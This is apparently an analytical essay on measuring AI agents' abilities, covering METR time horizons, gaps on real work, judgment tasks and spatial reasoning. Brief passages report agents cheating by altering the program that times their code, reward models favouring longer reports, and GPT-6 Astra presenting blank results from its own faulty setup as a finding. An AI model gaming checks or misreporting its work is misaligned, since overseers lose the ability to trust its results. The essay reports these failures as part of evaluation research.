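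METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. An agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs and p is the agent's predicted chance of success. METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). To stop groups of similar tasks from dominating the result, METR gives each task in a group of n a weight of 1/√n. A group of nine therefore counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

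A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems are not equivalent to a 1,000-hour task, because a mistake in one doesn't affect the next. For a 1,000-hour task, METR has in mind work like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

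### What a 12-hour horizon means

In March 2026 the leading model on this measure, Claude Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The simplest way to predict its performance on other tasks is to assume that the risk of failure is the same in every hour:

p = 2^(−t/h)

With h at 12 hours, this gives an 80% chance of success on tasks of 3.9 hours and a 99% chance on tasks of 10 minutes. An employer who needs 99% reliability would be limited to tasks of 10 minutes or less.

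The 80% horizon METR measured was much shorter, at just over an hour. A slope of about 0.6 reproduces this figure, and the table compares the resulting curve with the constant-risk model.

| Time a person needs | Success with constant risk | Success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 82% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 40% |
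| 48 hours | 6% | 30% |

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) gives almost the same pair of figures, 12 hours and 70 minutes, for GPT-6 Astra. This is probably a mix-up with Opus 4.6, since later reports give Astra a much longer horizon.

On the fitted curve, the model does worse than constant risk predicts on short tasks and better on long ones. One reason is that many failures come from missing skills rather than chance errors along the way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that lacks a necessary skill fails even if the task is short, and one that has all the necessary skills can often keep going for a long time. Long tasks therefore look less hopeless than compounding error suggests, but an employer can't make an agent reliable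 just by cutting the work into short pieces.

The other reason is that a few failures on very easy tasks can make a model look much less reliable on tasks that take an hour or two. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the fitting program flattened the whole curve to allow for that. When METR's analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to more than two. With a nine-hour horizon, a constant risk of failure would give an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, so most of the gap disappears.

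Extending the fitted curve to 99% reliability would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 20 seconds, but METR doesn't publish horizons at that level. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. So the measure is weakest at the level of reliability many employers want.

### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) updates METR's measurements with a new set of tasks. Some should take people far longer than the tasks in the old set. Others are open-ended and require judgment, and models still do worse than people on these. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that models can complete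 has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew slightly more than threefold a year. The pace had already picked up by January 2026, when METR put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023, with a range of 107 to 161 days. These figures do not show the slowdown that some forecasters expected as reinforcement learning became more expensive. In April, Lee calculated that models would complete week-long tasks sometime in 2027 if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months, but they did so in 2026.

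At the current pace, task length would grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year after 5.6 more doublings, which would take about 20 months, until the summer of 2028. This projection covers only tasks like METR's, and it assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the one before.

The second assumption has not always held. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relationship between human time and difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, the leading models crossed the easier range between GPT-4 in March 2023, at 4 minutes, and o1 in December 2024, at 40 minutes.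 Some of the apparent progress in those years was therefore easier to achieve than it looked. The later rise to 12 hours is more impressive because it came in the harder range.

### How far to trust the numbers

Estimates of any single model's horizon are very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an early estimate of 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20.

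The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other 26 times were estimates. Long tasks are expensive to time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. Most of the human times in the November set are estimates too. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, so a task labeled as 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160.

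The estimated 50% horizon also depends on the choice of tasks and statistical methods. ErnestScribbler (2026) pointed out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR averages only the successful human attempts. If several people gave up on a task, it is probably harder than the average suggests. The table shows how much correcting for this and making other reasonable changes would move the horizon.

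| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count failed human attempts | Rises by 28–47% |
| Leave out tasks that are public | Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use a different reasonable curve | Falls by up to 35% for recent models |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Falls by perhaps 30% for the best models, but possibly by nothing or by 60% |
| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | Falls by 10–15% for recent models |

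A model's training data may have included the answers to the public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and most of the difference came from a few tasks about optimizing machine learning code, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at.

Agents can also pass a task by cheating, for example by altering the program that measures how fast their code runs. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious attempts, which several people then review to correct the scores. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of these decisions can change a model's horizon considerably.

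The trend is much more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double but the growth rate would stay the same. An error could distort the trend only if it grew or shrank with the length of the task. For instance, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look too short, and models would be improving faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

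### Real work inside AI companies

Even a perfect measurement of how agents do on METR's tasks would not show how well they do ordinary work. METR writes its tasks so that someone new to a project can start immediately, and a program checks whether the result is right. In a real job, instructions are often incomplete, and the work has to fit with what colleagues are doing. An experienced employee also already knows the project, and may need much less time than the newcomers METR hires.

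OpenAI now measures its agents on its own researchers' work. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Figures it published in November show that such an intern needs supervision. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

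These results are compatible with the September announcement, since an agent that finishes some three-day tasks can still fail most half-day ones. They are harder to reconcile with a time horizon of a work week. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the tasks employees give them than on METR's original tasks.

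The writer and investor Ramez Naam has tried to measure this gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for real work. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam then used the same models' scores on an index of many benchmarks to estimate what METR's chart would predict for them. The predictions were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, or 41 times as long.

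Naam's comparison has some weaknesses. Its predictions are extrapolations, not METR's measurements of those models. Critics have also argued that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Even a small share of impossible tasks would greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Assuming a constant risk of failure throughout a task, this alone would make the horizon almost four times shorter. If 20% were impossible, the agent would have to succeed at all the others.

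Even so, these objections would have to explain a factor of more than 30, and other evidence points the same way. In November, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for employees, although two had the highest scores on Epoch's index of capabilities. METR's horizon is good evidence of what agents can do when the task is clear and the result is easy to check, but employers should expect much less from agents on other work.

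### Running a shop for four months

A work week is still short compared with most jobs, and there is much less evidence about agents that operate for months. Huxiu reports that a small San Francisco shop run by an AI alone lost $62,000 in its first four months. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff requests for time off without accounting for the consequences.

Neither mistake involved a hard problem. Any frontier model could explain why a shop has to pay its rent and needs enough staff on duty. The difficulty was in paying the rent and scheduling enough staff month after month while also handling other work. A time horizon can't capture this kind of failure. The mistakes added to the shop's costs, but no single one ended the task, so the AI would have passed a pass-or-fail test of whether the shop was still open after four months.

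One shop is weak evidence of what AI managers can do in general. Many new shops lose money under human owners, and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. But the result counts against the idea that an agent able to do each part of a manager's job can also do the whole job.

Reports about projects that last for days are more encouraging. Ethan Mollick, who had early access to GPT-6 Astra, found that it could work on one job for several days. In one case it combined programming, historical research and design to build a website where visitors can walk through the Library of Alexandria as it might have looked around 250 BC, read the scrolls and compare historians' theories about the library's decline. However, an occasional error in a virtual library does little harm, and Mollick could look at the result and ask for changes. Huxiu also notes that nearly all the positive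 examples came from people with early access or ties to OpenAI.

### Mistakes stated with confidence

An unreliable agent is much more useful if it can tell when it might be wrong, even if it makes just as many mistakes. If an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right but reports success on all of them, its employer has to check all 100 to find the 20 failures. If it instead marks 25 results as doubtful, and those include 18 of the failures, the employer can check just those 25. Of the other 75 results, 73 are right, which is 97%.

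Language models have often stated false things with complete confidence, as GPT-5 did when it invented answers to very specific factual questions. An invented fact does more damage on a long task than in a chat, because the agent may build on it for hours. By the time something goes wrong, the cause can be hundreds of steps back, and people who read only the final report may never find it.

Newer models show signs of handling uncertainty better. OpenAI asked Astra and an earlier model to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The earlier model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a site based on its own guesses. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to move into. Huxiu argues that asking has become more valuable as agents work for longer, because a wrong assumption now wastes more work. That seems right, but the example comes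 from OpenAI's own demonstration, and it shows Astra noticing a missing detail in a request, which is easier than noticing that something it seems to remember is false.

### A lag or a ceiling

Those who think current methods are enough see reliability as routine engineering. They can point to a trend that has held through several generations of models and repeatedly exceeded forecasts. The gap between METR's tasks and real work is only a small problem for their view if it stays the same size. A factor of thirty-three is about five doublings, so at the present pace real work would be only a year and a half behind. GPT-5 always passes some tasks and always fails others, which also fits their view, because developers can find the missing skills and train models on them.

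The main evidence against this is Naam's finding that the gap is growing. Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. If it keeps growing, agents will keep getting better at tasks a program can check while their usefulness at work improves much more slowly.

People who expect a few more breakthroughs would attribute this to problems that longer practice on checkable tasks doesn't solve. An agent that can't retain what it learns from its mistakes may miss the rent again next month. An agent that runs a business for months needs both factual accuracy and long-term memory. Khoja and Hiscott thought routine engineering would fix invented facts, but that long-term memory would take a breakthrough. The consistency Hassabis demands is essentially reliability, and nobody has shown a frontier model that meets that demand.

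The critics who want a different kind of system have their weakest case on long software tasks, where agents now finish a week's work. Their case is better where mistakes are permanent, because an agent that can't undo an action has to foresee its effects, and LeCun thinks language models lack this ability. Marcus's doubts about robustness also fit the low success rates on real tasks. But neither argument explains why horizons should stop growing. If the companies keep publishing figures for real work, and those horizons start to double as fast as METR's, there will be a strong case that routine engineering can solve the remaining problems. If they stay at a few minutes while METR's reach months, current training is missing something.

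## Judgment where success is hard to check

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR itself listed automatic scoring among five "systematic differences" between its original tasks and real work. No program can check whether a research question deserves a year of someone's time, or whether a lecture is dull. Current training methods are poorly suited to work that takes this kind of judgment.

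### Rewards without a checker

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for code a set of tests can supply one in seconds. Models sometimes cheat on the tests, but a developer who spots the trick can fix them. For an essay, developers commonly show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

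P = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If an answer's score, r, is one point higher than another's, the estimated chance that a person prefers it is 73%. With a two-point lead, the chance is 88%. The main model then trains on far more answers than people could read, with r as its reward.

This method rewards answers that people would prefer, and people can prefer an answer for bad reasons. If they slightly favor longer reports, for example, the reward model learns to score longer reports higher. The main model can add pages much more easily than insight, so its reports get longer and its scores rise without the work improving.

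Random mistakes by a judge do less harm than a steady bias. Suppose a judge's errors vary as much as the real quality of the answers does, and both follow a bell curve. Picking the highest-scored of 100 answers still gives 71% of the improvement a perfect judge would give, and averaging several judges gives more. Random mistakes therefore slow training down, while a steady bias pushes it in the wrong direction, so more training makes the result worse.

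### Substitutes for a checker

One remedy is a rubric, a list of criteria that an expert writes for each task. A rubric for a market report might require the report to name the main competitors and to warn that one sales figure is out of date. A person or a model can mark each criterion yes or no, which is easier to do consistently than giving an overall grade.

However, experts can't list everything that matters in advance, so a report can meet every criterion and still be useless. A model can also meet a high share of the criteria but rarely get the whole job right. AA-Briefcase, a test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, gives models weeks-long office projects with thousands of source files, such as emails and meeting transcripts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the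 criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. As an illustration, a model that met each of 20 unrelated criteria 84% of the time would meet all 20 on about 3% of tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines the rubric with head-to-head comparisons of analysis and presentation, which are hard to break down into criteria.

Overall judgments catch more than a rubric does, but human judges' standards drift. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes grading eight entries in an AI safety competition, seven of them in one long evening. A script showed that Schipper's standard had slipped by three quarters of a level as the grading went on.

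A model can grade around the clock, but it may have the same blind spots as the model it is grading. When Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to rebuild Auden's literature course, the model used critic agents to go over every word and fact-checkers to compare the claims with the sources. Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, the next was a children's game about ringing bells, and the model explained the poems' rhythms confidently without considering what Auden had written about them. The AI fixed each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick noticed it. Mollick wasn't always sure whether the AI or the instructions were at fault, or whether tastes simply differed, and a training program needs a definite answer to that question.

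Developers could also wait for real results, which don't depend on a judge's opinion but come slowly and involve a lot of luck. Suppose one way of planning product launches succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need about 390 launches planned each way to have a good chance of telling which is better.

Mollick also told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. It screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 city and county governments, and designed a newsletter that tells equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick, who regularly evaluates business plans, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced this one. The AI estimated its chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick didn't take the business past a demonstration, but even a full year of trading would have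 produced only one result, and a good plan could easily have failed.

### METR's judgment tasks

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues added to METR's tests some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed evaluations of AI for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. A good designer has to choose an ability worth measuring and foresee how a model might pass without having it. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the designs useful.

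In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This also makes them a poor source of rewards for training models to argue.

Models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR describes the models of a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar was lower than the standard METR requires of evaluations it would run.

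METR's staff would probably reject many human designs too, but neither Newsroom America nor Faisal reports how many would have passed, so the result doesn't show how far models are behind a typical researcher. METR also had only a few tasks of this kind. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

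### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI avoids some of these problems by testing AI on work its employees already do. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, from early 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI agents to do three such tasks. He picked tasks that needed long planning, creativity and taste, and the agents failed all three.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, expanded this into a larger test with five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. They graded six models by the criteria Epoch applies to its employees, where 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

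Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of those tasks if a person had submitted them. The models may also have met the easier criteria first, so the score doesn't mean they are two thirds of the way to automating the work. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

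In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would have suspected the setup after seeing so many blank results, but a program that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report would not have detected the mistake.

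In the design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to copy, but it crammed so much information into a chart that readers would have struggled to follow it. An Epoch designer given the same assignment made a clean, simple one. But Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

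Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short when Hong repeated the test in November. Epoch's standard partly reflects its house style, and another organization might have accepted some of the work. The test is therefore better evidence about whether models can replace Epoch's staff than about whether they can do research and design in general.

### Whether skill carries over

The main dispute is whether training AI on checkable work also makes it better at work that is hard to check. Amodei thinks it does. Todd (2026) argues this more fully in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, saying that skeptics mistake weaker performance on hard-to-check tasks for slow improvement. Todd thinks tasks differ only in how hard they are to check, so the standard methods still work on the harder ones but take longer. On this view, AI is just a couple of years behind on harder-to-check work, although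 it may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

Several tests without a simple automatic checker do show fast progress. The Remote Labor Index has 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and video editing. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and that the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the score at launch and the score for Fable 5, a forerunner of Fable 5.2. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) has figures for research tasks at OpenAI, some of which are easier to check.

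| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% at launch | 15.8% for Fable 5, eight months later |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2–4 hours, done without help | 23% in March 2026 | 46% in October |
| OpenAI research tasks of 4–8 hours, done without help | 13% in March 2026 | 35% in October |
| METR's evaluation design | "Clearly below the bar" a year ago | "Borderline above the bar" for Opus 5.5 |

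At OpenAI, agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at the March success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. If their success rate falls by another 11 points when task length doubles again, that length roughly quadrupled, which is close to METR's pace. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success, so agents' ability to do harder tasks some of the time may be improving faster than their reliability.

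Another test, GDPval, suggests that the lack of an automatic way to check work isn't always the main obstacle. It covers 44 occupations and consists mostly of research and writing, which no program can grade well. Yet Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* finds GDPval closer to being solved than the Remote Labor Index or APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law. GDPval's tasks are self-contained, so models may struggle more with tasks that depend on a messy context than with tasks that lack a right answer.

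None of this proves that skill carries over, because developers can also train directly on office work, using rubrics and human judges. Some of the rise came from the better harnesses that the Center for AI Safety gave the newer models.

Most of the evidence on the other side is about uneven progress. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found a speedup on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may have sped up less on work that is hard to check. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and reported a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 specifically on verifiable tasks.

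Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on AA-Briefcase and a version of GDPval, where a judge rates the finished work. But Fable 5.2 also made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, so its gains aren't limited to tasks where success is easy to check.

Todd argues that harder-to-check tasks only take longer. This is right if the judges are merely inconsistent, because more data and more judges will average out their errors, but not if they share a bias that models can exploit. Both kinds of error occur, and their mix probably differs by field. A biased judge is less of a problem in architecture than in philosophy, because a client will eventually have to use the building.

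### Grading the problem

People who think current methods are enough regard improving judgment as routine engineering. They would write better rubrics, use more judges and train on a wider range of tasks, and they expect the remaining gap to close as it did in mathematics. Khoja and Hiscott didn't rate this problem, because judgment isn't one of the ten abilities in the definition they used. Sutskever's complaint about poor generalization implies that improving judgment needs a breakthrough, since a model that generalized well would need little training on graded tasks in each new field.

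Sutton thinks generative AI can't evaluate its own output. If he is right, judgment where success is hard to check would require a different kind of system, one that learns from the consequences of its actions. Astra made the kind of mistake he has in mind when it misread its failed runs. Marcus's prediction that Astra would do best where answers can be checked has also held up so far.

A developer could test the central question by giving one of two copies of a model much more reinforcement learning, using only tasks that a program can check. Experts would then compare work by both copies and by human professionals, without knowing the source of each piece, in fields where neither copy had received graded practice. If the extra training improved the judged work almost as much as the scores on checkable tasks, Amodei and Todd would be right, and the gap should close without a new invention.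 If only the checkable scores rose, developers would need a trustworthy judge for each field, or a new way of learning for fields without one.

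## Seeing, moving and predicting the physical world

Physical work usually has clear tests of success, which research and design lack. For example, a glass placed on a shelf either stays there or falls off. People still see, predict and handle the physical world much better than AI does, although the gap in seeing shrank quickly during 2026.

How much seeing, moving and predicting the physical world matters depends on the definition of human-level AI. Chollet's definition requires physical skill, those of Mollick and of Hendrycks and colleagues don't, and OpenAI's leaves the question open. Vision still matters under the definitions that don't require physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues count a sense of how objects behave as part of their vision score, and a model has to read a screen to do the computer work in Mollick's definition.

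The gap consists of three separate problems. Visual and spatial reasoning means working out what is in a scene and where. Intuitive physics is the everyday sense of what will happen next, for example that a ball rolling behind a sofa will come out at the other end. Physical skill means moving a body to get a result. A tennis spectator can see the ball and predict its path but be unable to return it.

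### Reading a scene

In 2025 GPT-5 scored 18 points below people on SPACE, the spatial test that Khoja and Hiscott cited. The gap was larger on MindCube, their test of spatial memory, where GPT-5 scored 59.7% and people score about 95%, according to Epoch AI. In MindCube, a model gets a few photographs of a scene and has to work out how the scene would look after a movement, including parts the photographs don't show.

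By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had nearly caught up on tests like these. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with five other general-purpose systems on 55 benchmarks, including MindCube, but reported only one combined score for each ability.

Two newer tests are harder for models. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) contains 125 puzzles that a player solves by clicking and dragging, such as moving a sofa around a corridor corner. A program creates new versions of each puzzle, so a model can't have memorized the answers. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions about things that a picture or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones.

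| Test | Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial problems in two dimensions (Rasheed and colleagues) | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Three-dimensional scenes and several viewpoints (Rasheed and colleagues) | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| All interactive puzzles (Ding and colleagues) | 74.1 | 94.1 |
| Puzzles that unfold over time (Ding and colleagues) | 52.0 | 94.7 |
| What a scene implies (Guo and colleagues) | 53.6 | 93.1 |

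Rasheed and colleagues used existing benchmarks, and companies may have trained their models on similar questions, which could explain part of the difference. Guo and colleagues kept only 15% of the questions they wrote, dropping some because reviewers disagreed about the answer, which somewhat inflates the human score on the last test. But that can't account for a gap of 40 points.

Most of the failures are errors in seeing rather than reasoning. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53% of them, the model misread something visible, such as the size of a gap or the direction a person was facing. In 41% it failed to infer something hidden, and in only 5% it drew a wrong conclusion from the right facts. Scores on this test are rising fast, though. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, got 30.0%.

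Models have particular trouble when a scene changes. *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can predict such changes. People scored 87.2%, and the best model tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%. Stronger models would probably do better, but Astra scored 52.0 on puzzles that unfold over time, which suggests that stronger models have the same weakness.

Exact distances are hard for a different reason. A camera turns an object of height H at distance Z into an image of height

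h = f × H / Z

where f is the camera's focal length. A toy car one meter away therefore looks the same size as a car 20 times larger at 20 meters, and a model has to judge the distance from other clues. On 500 spatial questions in *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), Astra got 92.8% right when they concerned relative position but only 27.4% when they concerned distance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, did slightly better than Astra overall. This weakness matters less than it seems to, because a robot can carry a depth sensor, and a general model can call on a specialist program. Rasheed and colleagues found that the best general model made about 2.3 times as much error as a specialist when reconstructing a scene in three dimensions.

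Fairly simple fixes have raised scores on spatial tests. In *MindCube*, Wang et al. (2026) trained a model to draw a map of the scene before answering. This raised its accuracy from 37.8% to 57.8%, and reinforcement learning added another 3.5 points. Software around a model also helps. One framework, *SpatialBrain* (2026), raised GPT-5.6 Sol's MindCube score by 20.4 points. *Spatial Harness* (2026) describes another, which rebuilds the scene in a physics engine, and reports scores of up to 72.67% for older or smaller models.

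Ding and colleagues also tested whether practice on puzzles carries over to real scenes. They trained a small model with 9 billion weights on 55,000 solved puzzles, and its success rate on new ones rose from 1.6% to 33.1%. Its score on questions about videos of real rooms rose by 9.9 points, although the training contained no such videos. These gains suggest that at least some of the gap in spatial reasoning comes from a lack of suitable practice. A program can generate as many of these puzzles as a developer wants.

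### Working from a screen

Poor visual perception also held back agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Around the end of 2025, METR reported that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks, partly because of poor perception. At that ratio, a model that could complete five-hour programming tasks half the time would have the same success rate on visual computer tasks of only three to seven and a half minutes.

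AI agents have become much better at using computers. When the computer-use test OSWorld launched, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best agent completed 12.24%, according to systems-analysis.ru. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on a corrected version of the test, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

The test's makers had released a harder version, OSWorld 2.0, in June, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the tasks that work without internet access, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. That score includes partial credit. According to Epoch AI, each task has an average of about 27 weighted checkpoints, and an agent gets credit for those it passes. An agent would therefore lose only a little for filing an expense report with one wrong total, even though an accountant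 would reject the whole report.

Models' full completion rates are far lower than their partial scores. When OSWorld 2.0 appeared, Claude Opus 4.8 earned a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of tasks. For MiniMax M3, a weaker model, Steel.dev lists a partial score of 22.3% and a full completion rate of 4.6%.

Poor reliability now limits agents that use computers more than poor vision does. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right item in a crowded professional program, Astra scored 92.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.9%. The agents that failed OSWorld 2.0 tasks in June mostly lost track of requirements, missed information that arrived partway through or didn't check their work. Agents have these problems on long tasks in general.

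### Intuitive physics

Researchers often test a model's intuitive physics the way psychologists test babies, who look longer at events that seem impossible. They show the model a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that vanishes behind a screen, and check which it rates as less likely. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) lists the four principles behind one such test, IntPhys 2: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move along unbroken paths and don't pass through each other. The best models of 2025 did barely better than chance on IntPhys 2.

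A test from November 2026 shows that the problem is far from solved. IntPhys-X, introduced in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026), requires a model to combine what it sees with what it hears. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gets about 50%. In one task, the model first learns which sound goes with which movement of three cups. It then hears a series of sounds and has to work out where the ball ends up. People got 84.4% right, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 50.8%.

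Gemini did better where it could take a shortcut. It scored 66.1% on a task where a single mismatched light and sound is enough to rule out an answer. It scored 79.0% at matching real recordings to the right material, but only 58.5% on artificial pairs of clips that differed only in the material. Villar-Corrales and colleagues suspect that such models remember how familiar objects usually sound instead of working out the answer from the clip.

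Part of the gap may arise because some of the models receive only 1.6 to 5 video frames per second. People's accuracy at judging whether sound and picture were synchronized fell from 95.0% to 72.1% when they watched at two frames per second. Feeding models more frames would require more computation but no new idea. It would be less likely to improve their performance on the cup task, which is hard because it requires keeping track of a series of moves.

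### Two ways to predict a scene

Developers build world models, which let a system compare plans before it acts, in two main ways.

The first way is to generate the future as video. The model receives the latest frames and a proposed action, such as turning left, and produces the next frame. Most current versions use diffusion, which takes several passes per frame but can produce different futures from different starting noise. But a realistic frame can be wrong. When Rasheed and colleagues had Astra and an image model brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley, the result showed five pins instead of four. A robot that planned around an invented object like the fifth pin would make a bad plan.

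The second way is LeCun's JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of the scene instead of its appearance. During training, a student network receives a clip with parts hidden. A teacher network receives the whole clip and turns each part into a list of numbers that summarizes it. The student learns to predict the teacher's numbers for the hidden parts. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, so the two improve together.

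If both networks gave the same summary for every scene, the student's predictions would always be perfect, but the summaries would be worthless. Villar-Corrales and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, prevent this by having the networks sort their inputs into a large set of learned categories and rewarding them for using all the categories about equally.

To plan with such a model, a program proposes many series of actions, predicts the summary each would lead to, and picks the one closest to the goal. If p is the predicted summary and g is the summary of a picture of the goal, the cost of a plan is

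cost = ½ × (|p − g| + 1 − cos(p, g))

The first term measures how far apart the numbers are. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a perfect match incurs no penalty.

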